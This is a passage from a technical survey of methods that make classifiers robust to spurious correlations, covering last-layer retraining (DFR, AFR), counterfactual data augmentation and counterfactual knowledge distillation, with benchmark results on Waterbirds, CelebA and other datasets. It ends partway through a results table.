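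Labelling every shortcut does help. UrbanCars, a dataset from the Whac-A-Mole study, has two classes of car and two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object, which makes eight groups. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, group balancing with labels for all eight raised worst-group accuracy from 56.8% to 82.7%. But each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, and the smallest groups shrink quickly. In UrbanCars, both cues disagree with the label in only 0.25% of each class, or about ten images out of 4,000. Subsampling every group to that size would leave about 80 of the 7,989 training images. With a third shortcut of the same strength, a class of 4,000 would average only half an image in which all three cues disagree with the label, so there would often be no such image to upweight.

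## Retraining only the last layer

Every method so far changes how the whole network trains. It is also possible to leave the trained network alone except for its final step, which is simple enough to refit on a few hundred images. Most of the network turns a picture x into a list of numbers h(x), called features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The last layer then gives each feature a weight and adds them up:

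score(x) = w · h(x) + b

With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. ERM trains the feature extractor h and the last-layer weights w together. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may lack features that describe the bird, or it may have them but give the background features too much weight. In the second case, a new w is enough to fix the problem.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

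Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, bet on the second case. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train the network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute h(x) for a set of held-out images with group labels.
3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
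4. Fit a new linear layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) that sets many of them to exactly zero.

Steps 3 and 4 run ten times with different random draws, and the final layer uses the average of the resulting weights. The held-out images come from the validation set. The smallest group in that set has 133 images for Waterbirds and 182 for CelebA (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*), so a balanced draw from the four groups has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.

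| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO but needs no group labels on the training set. The comparison slightly favours DFR, which fits weights to validation images that group DRO uses only to choose settings. DFR also beat the well-tuned ERM networks of Idrissi and colleagues by seven to nine points, so a weak baseline does not fully explain its gain over ERM.

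DFR also takes little compute to tune and fit. It has one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty. Once Kirichenko and colleagues had computed the features for the 1.2 million images of an ImageNet variant, they could fit the last layer in minutes on a single graphics processor. Tuning group DRO requires retraining the whole network for each combination of settings.

### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

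Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To test the effect of backgrounds, they used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. A last layer fitted to ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly against plain black, but only 86% when the objects were pasted onto random backgrounds. Refitting the layer on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy for objects on black, on random backgrounds and on paintings. When the refitting set also included ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped only a little. Some drop is expected because the background helps predict the class in ordinary photographs.

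For textures, they measured shape bias, the share of predictions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes. They refit the last layer on data from Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures.

| What was trained | Data | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
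| last layer only | stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| last layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| whole network | stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Training a new last layer on stylised images alone raised shape bias about a fifth as much as training the whole network did, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 11 points. The original network evidently had some shape features that its last layer underused. But most of the difference between the first and fourth rows seems to depend on features that an ImageNet network doesn't have.

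### Does ERM already learn the core features?

The most direct evidence comes from removing the background at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network by ERM on a version of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94%, respectively. Training on grey backgrounds gave 95.5%, so both networks trained with ordinary backgrounds could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without them.

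However, these networks had first trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to a network trained only on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. ImageNet training had therefore already produced most of the useful features. Izmailov and colleagues rightly advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

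The Dominoes datasets give better evidence because the networks start from random weights. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, which is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. The label follows the bottom half, and the top digit agrees with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that at 100% agreement, ERM networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear layer fitted to balanced data still classified the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. At 95% and 99% agreement, the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

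So ERM often learns the core feature, unless the shortcut is both perfect and much simpler, but it might learn that feature less well than a method designed for robustness. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained with ERM and with group methods such as group DRO. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across their six image and text datasets, no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a satellite dataset whose held-out images were more recent than its training images. Group DRO trains every layer, but most of its benefit seems to come from weighting the features better in the last one.

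Of the ℓ2 penalty strengths tried with ERM on CelebA, zero gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. The penalty had made the last layer rely less on gender without improving the features, which changes how to read the earlier results on regularisation. Starting from a stronger network had more effect. ERM followed by DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with a large ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet.

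### Why unbalanced data seemed to be enough

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out images. LaBonte and colleagues removed this requirement by sampling held-out images equally from each class instead of each group. On Waterbirds, this class-balanced last-layer retraining reached 92.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.4% for their own version of DFR and 81.9% for class-balanced ERM. On CelebA, the three methods reached 73.7%, 87.0% and 67.2%, respectively.

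LaBonte and colleagues also reported that splitting the training set at random, running ERM on one part and refitting the last layer on the other could beat class-balanced ERM on the whole set by up to 17%. This happened even though both parts had the same shortage of minority images and the procedure used no extra data or labels. They called the gain a "free lunch" and left it unexplained.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined why retraining the last layer on held-out images improves worst-group accuracy. It first considered an explanation based on neural collapse, a tendency for the features of all training images in a class to shrink towards the class average. The majority group dominates that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would be biased. The features of held-out images don't collapse in this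 way. A new layer fitted to them by gradient descent should move towards the boundary with the widest margin, which earlier theory links, under certain conditions, to the best worst-group accuracy.

To test the first part, they measured how widely features spread within classes relative to the spread between classes:

NC₁ = (1 / number of classes) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between†)

The two Σ terms are covariance matrices, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would make NC₁ zero. Computing NC₁ exactly for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds takes about 150 gigabytes of memory, so the study used a new estimate, based on random vectors, that needs about 2.3 megabytes. On two image and two text datasets, NC₁ dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data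 differed by less than a factor of ten.

The results did not support the second part of the hypothesis either. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the new layer had not reached the widest-margin boundary. Hill and colleagues therefore rejected their hypothesis.

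They then tested a simpler hypothesis, that retraining helps when the held-out set has better-balanced groups than the training set. They set the group ratio (the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples) to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the ERM and retraining stages, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM baseline on the images that the two-stage method held out.

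Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when its held-out set had the higher group ratio, and it did worse when the held-out set had the lower one. With equal ratios, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues correlated the two methods' accuracies across the ratios. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), where one of the five coefficients was 0.35. A correlation only shows that the two accuracies rise and fall together, so the comparison at matched and unmatched ratios is stronger evidence. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0, or exact balance. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which they say does best with some excess of majority examples.

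The same pattern appeared at the datasets' natural group ratios. Without class balancing, retraining on held-out data was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. The exceptions were a few class-balanced runs in which retraining beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation, perhaps because of the particular examples held out.

A weak baseline accounts for most of the "free lunch" from retraining the last layer. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by upsampling, which lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets. Refitting a linear layer avoids the instability of upsampling during ERM and could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network.

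On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes gives every group a quarter of the weight, as DFR does. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so class balancing gives blond men about 3% of the weight instead of the 25% that DFR gives them. That fits the 13-point gap between the two methods on CelebA and the lack of a gap on Waterbirds.

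Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer retraining works mainly because it uses better group balance, and that DFR probably sets an upper limit on how well versions without group labels can perform. They don't explain how ERM learns both kinds of feature, or how a better-balanced set shifts the weight between them.

### Balancing groups through the loss

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) tries to create this balance without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%, giving each held-out example i the weight

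μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γ · p̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the ERM network assigns to the correct class, β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

With γ = 0, only β is left, and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining. On Waterbirds, each class then has half the total weight, but about 95% of each class belongs to its majority group, so each minority group gets only about 2.5% of the total. With γ = 4.4, a waterbird whose correct class the network gives a probability of 0.10 counts about 50 times as much as one whose correct class gets 0.99, since e^(4.4 · 0.89) ≈ 50. Most of the badly predicted birds are on the background that is unusual for their class. Qiu and colleagues found that, at this setting, the four groups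 had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

AFR needs held-out images because a network that has fitted its training set gives nearly every training image a high p̂, whatever its group, which leaves little difference in p̂ for the formula to use. JTT avoids this by stopping its first network early, but it took about three times as long as ERM overall. AFR took 6% longer than ERM and reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, but only 82.0% on CelebA.

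The CelebA result reflects a limit on how well the loss can identify the worst group. Blond men are the worst group, but the second-worst is 14 times as large, so it takes most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the ERM predictions and class labels, and it could not balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached 86%. AFR should also have the same problem with mislabelled images as JTT.

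Group labels also matter for tuning. Qiu and colleagues chose γ using a validation set with group labels, although on Waterbirds about five labelled images were nearly enough. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) used no group labels at any stage. Without them, AFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. DFR, given class labels instead of group labels, reached 90.3% and 72.2%, close to LaBonte and colleagues' results with class balancing.

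### Does the retrained network still use the shortcut?

Good worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but no malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant validation and test images.

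| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. Benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose to only 77.7%.

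Le and colleagues object to how the retrained network reaches its answers. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction still highlighted the patch in some cases, though less than the lesion. When they examined single features, they found that some responded only to the lesion, some only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and some to the lesion until a patch appeared, then to the patch instead. DFR had kept some features of this last kind.

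This evidence is suggestive but not proof. Le and colleagues warn that heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets. A mixed feature is also harmless if the last layer can cancel its unwanted part. For example, if one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lesion. The accuracies are also hard to interpret. After retraining, the network classified both benign and malignant images more accurately with a patch than without one, which would not happen if it simply treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

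Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, avoid most of these problems by measuring the output directly. They use a Dominoes dataset with a digit joined to a small photograph, and the label follows the photograph. They swap the photograph for another one and record how much the output changes (E_core), then do the same with the digit (E_spurious). The network's reliance on the core feature is the average of

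E_core / (E_core + E_spurious)

ERM on the correlated data scored 69.9%, and DFR raised this to 81.6%. A network trained on data where the digit carried no information scored 95.6%, so DFR closed a little under half of the gap. At least on this dataset, Le and colleagues were therefore right about their main point, that DFR reduces reliance on a spurious feature but doesn't remove it.

Chew and Wang trace much of the remainder to the step just before the last layer. A convolutional network computes each feature at many positions in the image and then averages them. Chew and Wang found that single positions usually responded to either the photograph or the digit, while the average mixed the two. They replaced the average with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it together with the last layer. This brought reliance on the core feature to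 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well, which involves more parameters, reached only 85.7%.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. With networks that were not pretrained, accuracy on minority groups rose from 75.6% to 79.0% on Dominoes and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. On digits where colour was the shortcut, the module gave no real advantage over DFR, because the colour and the digit occupy the same positions.

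### What frozen features rule out

Some failures cannot be fixed by retraining the last layer. If a waterbird and a landbird have the same features h(x), they get the same score whatever w is. The car-and-truck version of Dominoes comes close to this extreme case. When the top digit matched the label perfectly, the network could predict the label from the digit alone, so its features contained too little information about vehicles for a linear layer to recover, even with balanced data.

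Sometimes earlier layers contain useful information that is lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore selects features from all layers before fitting a new last layer. This usually worked better than refitting on the final features alone, although most of the selected features still came from the deeper layers. The method can only use features that some layer already computes.

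Fragile features raise a different problem. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to a picture, the score changes by

w · (h(x + δ) − h(x))

Refitting changes w but not the term in brackets. Shrinking all the weights doesn't help, because it shrinks the original score by the same factor. The new layer becomes harder to attack only if it moves weight to features that δ can barely change and that also predict the label.

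Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does not encourage the new last layer to avoid non-robust features. Its held-out images are unperturbed, and balancing the groups penalises only features that stop predicting the label when the background changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) use non-robust features even when robust ones are available, so the new layer is likely to use them too.

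Training the new layer on perturbed images would at least favour features that withstand perturbation, but the frozen features would still limit the result. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) took an ordinarily trained network, froze everything except the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift signals throughout the network, and trained those on perturbed images. The network gained limited robustness. Retraining only the last layer would probably achieve less, because it cannot alter the features at all.

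*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that a new last layer trained on frozen features from an adversarially trained network can keep the robustness of those features. However, *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that refitting the last layer on ordinary images can reduce robustness by more than it raises accuracy.

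## Counterfactual data augmentation

Reweighting and last-layer retraining both need training images from minority groups, such as photographs of waterbirds in forests. When these images are missing, counterfactual data augmentation creates them by editing existing ones. Each edit changes one chosen property of an image, and the label stays the same or changes to match.

### Two edits of one gull

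Suppose a training photograph shows a gull over the sea and is labelled "waterbird". Replacing the sea with a forest changes only the spurious feature, so the label stays "waterbird". Replacing the gull with a sparrow over the original sea changes the core feature, so the label becomes "landbird".

Both new pictures belong to minority groups, and either edit could break the correlation between background and label in Waterbirds. If every training image gained a copy on the opposite background, waterbirds would make up 23% of the images on water and 23% of those on land. If every image gained a copy with the opposite kind of bird, each background would have equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds.

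Changing the background requires knowing that the background is the problem, while changing the bird requires knowing only what makes a bird a waterbird. When the bird is changed, everything left alone, including a watermark that nobody noticed, appears with both labels, which is an advantage that group labels don't offer.

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits that keep the label make a model less sensitive to changes that shouldn't affect its prediction, while edits that flip the label make it more sensitive to changes that should. Research on language usually reserves the word "counterfactual" for edits that flip the label.

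### Who makes the edits

The best-known early examples are texts that people rewrote by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Each rewritten review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each review, but for 60 reviews the researchers accepted neither version. It is unclear whether rewriting is worth the cost. Joshi and He cite one study in which rewritten examples helped with question answering only if they were much cheaper than new ones, and another in which the two cost about the same.

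Language models can do the rewriting instead of people. *CORE* (2022) retrieves passages that carry the opposite label, extracts their main words and gives those words to GPT-3 as material for a minimal edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits are too simplistic, so it lets a model rewrite more freely. The resulting texts improved sentiment classification and in some settings worked better than human rewrites.

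For images, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use a mask r that is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. With x̂ as the filling, the two edits of the gull photograph x are

- new background: r · x + (1 − r) · x̂, with the label "waterbird";
- no bird: (1 − r) · x + r · x̂, with the label "not waterbird".

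The second edit removes the gull without adding a sparrow. Training then penalises the network by −ln(1 − P(waterbird)) if it still predicts a waterbird. Since Waterbirds has only two classes, this amounts to labelling an empty sea "landbird" and an empty forest "waterbird". The network learns to associate empty backgrounds with the wrong class, which offsets the original correlation but could hurt accuracy where the background predicts the class well.

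Chang and colleagues tried several fillings, including a ready-made generative network that paints over the gap to match its surroundings:

| Training images added | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| bird replaced by grey | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| bird replaced by its own pixels, shuffled | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| bird painted over by the generative network | 95.2% | 85.6% |
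| background replaced by random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| painted-over birds and noise backgrounds | 94.8% | 89.6% |

The last column combines both minority groups, so it is not worst-group accuracy. Landbirds on water make up 78% of those test images, so the combined figure could hide a low score for waterbirds on land.

The filling evidently matters. Shuffled pixels made the network perform worse than no edits at all, perhaps because it could learn to recognise the scrambled patch without learning anything about birds. The outline of a gap can also reveal what was there, so Chang and colleagues cut out rectangles instead of exact silhouettes when they removed objects from ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes.

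Chang and colleagues also measured how much the background still influenced the network on ImageNet-9. They put each test object on a background from another class and recorded how much the predicted probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points without edits, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with painted-over objects. Yet shuffled backgrounds gave higher accuracy on these images than painted-over objects did, 53.3% against 50.0%. Some of the benefit of shuffling must therefore have come from something other than ignoring backgrounds, and they suggest that the extra pictures of objects helped the network recognise them.

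The gains were smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras. For cameras at new locations, the best combination of the two edits raised the area under the ROC curve (where guessing scores 50) from 70.2 to 72.3, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

### Edits teach only what they change

Flipping the label works without anyone naming the shortcut, but it depends on editing all the core features. Joshi and He show why with a linear model. The label y is −1 or +1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean plus random noise of variance one. The core features have means μ_r and the spurious features have means μ_s. Fitting the label by least squares gives the weights

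w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²), where μ combines μ_r and μ_s

so spurious features get weight on exactly the same terms as core ones. Now add a copy of every example with the opposite label. The ideal edit moves the core features by −2yμ_r, which takes them to the average position of the other class, and leaves the spurious features where they were. In the enlarged dataset, the spurious features average zero for both labels, so they no longer predict anything and their weights drop to zero.

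The model also learns to ignore any core feature that the editor leaves unchanged. If someone turns gulls into "landbirds" by changing only their bills, webbed feet appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer help predict the label.

Joshi and He compare the harm from such incomplete edits with the harm from not editing at all. They test on data in which the spurious features are pure noise, and define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal model. Let μ_r and μ_s both have length one, and let a be the share of ‖μ_r‖² that belongs to the edited features. The two errors work out as

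- no edits: 1/6
- incomplete edits: 1/2 − a/(1 + a)

If the edits cover a fifth of the core signal (a = 0.2), the error is 1/3, twice as large as with no edits. If they cover all of it, the error is zero. By this calculation, editing increases the error whenever a is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767 because they neglect the correlation between edited and unedited core features that share a label. With either threshold, editing only a small part of the core signal can be worse than editing nothing.

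To test this on real text, they used pairs of sentences from SNLI, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted human edits by type and trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 700 original pairs plus 700 edited versions, all of one type. The comparison model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column gives accuracy on test pairs with one type of edit:

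| Edits in training | Swapped words | Inserted words | Swapped phrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| swapped words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| swapped phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on swapped or inserted words improved accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other types shown, as the linear analysis predicts. Training on swapped phrases transferred better, perhaps because that category is broader and overlaps with the others. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. There, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit, and only training on negation edits lowered accuracy, by two to three points on swapped words and phrases.

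As expected, accuracy on MultiNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. But collecting more edits did not keep helping. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MultiNLI than the same amount of edited data, probably because crowd workers kept making the same few kinds of change. Stronger models also gained less from edited data, which left the older BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI about the same (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

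Adding the human-edited pairs even strengthened a known shortcut in SNLI, where sentence pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are mostly contradictions. This is presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### Errors that come from the generator

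A generative model can easily make thousands of edits, but it usually has to learn from the same biased data as the classifier. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that such models have trouble separating features that occur together. If nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, a generator asked to make a man blond may also make him look like a woman. The new label, "blond", is then correct, but the image falls into the majority group of blond women.

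In the linear model, if an edit moves the spurious features to the other class's average along with the core features, the spurious features stay exactly as predictive in the enlarged dataset as before, because the edited images only add more examples of the original correlation.

Some methods avoid this problem by building in the separation. One earlier generator, the Counterfactual Generative Network, has separate components for shape, texture and background. Reddy and colleagues object that this fixed list doesn't suit data with other factors, and that removing one correlation doesn't require modeling every factor. They also explain that mixing patches from different images doesn't work because, if the digit 1 is usually white on green, any patch cut from a picture of a 1 still has that combination. Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*,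 shift the network's internal features instead of generating images.

The same difficulty arises with reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model rewrite answers to change a property that should affect their quality, and labels which version is better. These rewrites can accidentally change spurious properties too, such as formatting. The method therefore adds neutral pairs, made by attaching two answers to one question to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, training corrects a reward model that still scores the one with bullet points higher. This handles accidental changes without anyone having to list them.

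### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Another way to deal with bad edits is to have someone check them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, develop a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses the classifier's own mistakes to decide what to edit:

1. Train a classifier, called the student, by ERM.
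2. For each image, have a generator look for a small but realistic change that flips the student's decision.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who says whether the correct label has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training set with its original label. If it has, discard the image.
5. Retrain the student on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the student relies on backgrounds and is given the image of the gull over the sea. The generator turns the sea into forest, and the student classifies the bird as a landbird. The teacher still identifies it as a gull, so the image enters the training set as a waterbird on land. This doesn't require knowing beforehand that the background is the shortcut. The method can also add examples to a group that has none, a case where group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot work.

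The usual validation set contains the same shortcut, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues instead use "feedback accuracy", the share of edits for which the teacher agrees that the label changed. This share should rise as the student comes to rely on the core feature, because changing its decision increasingly requires changing the bird.

The teacher may be a person, a program that checks whether the edit falls inside a mask of the relevant region, or a second network trained on data without the shortcut (an "oracle"). All three worked on a simple artificial dataset, and the oracle worked best. When the teacher answered at random, the student did no better than chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's accurate answers and not just from the extra images.

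The generator is equally important. Bender and colleagues use SCE, which edits images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step. On microscope images of tissue, SCE raised average accuracy over the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three other generators, one left it at 55.3% and the other two lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. Some of the alternatives have trouble finding an edit that flips the classifier's decision, and some tend to edit features that cover few pixels, so they can miss a shortcut as large as the background.

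### A comparison with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender compared counterfactual distillation with four other remedies in April 2026, under conditions much harsher than those of Waterbirds. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** an artificial task in which the network must say whether a small square is dark or bright. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** the label is whether a person is smiling, and the shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
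- **CelebA Blond:** the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the label is whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the label is the stage of development of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class's images, which left two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and split 98% to 2% in the other, which left only one minority group of that size. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in all and 117 in the smallest group.

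Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender tested two methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour. Both compare images of one class with and without the shortcut to look for a direction v in the network's internal features that corresponds to it. P-ClArC sets the features of every image to the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty, roughly (∇f · v)², on how strongly its output responds to movement along v.

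All methods started from the same ResNet-18, trained from random weights by ERM. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. Here the methods that need group labels had the true ones:

| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
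| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
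| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

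Counterfactual distillation had the best average in six of the nine cases, and Delzer and Bender call it the most consistently effective method. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. Mean worst-group accuracy across the nine cases was 63.4% for counterfactual distillation, 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for group DRO, 47.9% for P-ClArC and 35.8% for last-layer retraining, compared with 22.3% for ERM.

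On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, counterfactual distillation left average performance unchanged and lowered worst-group performance. The edited tissue images looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender could not explain the drop. The method has a practical weakness here, because only an expert can judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic or what its correct label should be.

In practice, group labels are rarely available, so the study also inferred them with SpRAy, a technique that clusters heatmaps, as ExMap does. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the clusters by hand. For four of the nine cases they found no usable grouping at all. These are the results for the other five, in the same format:

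| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
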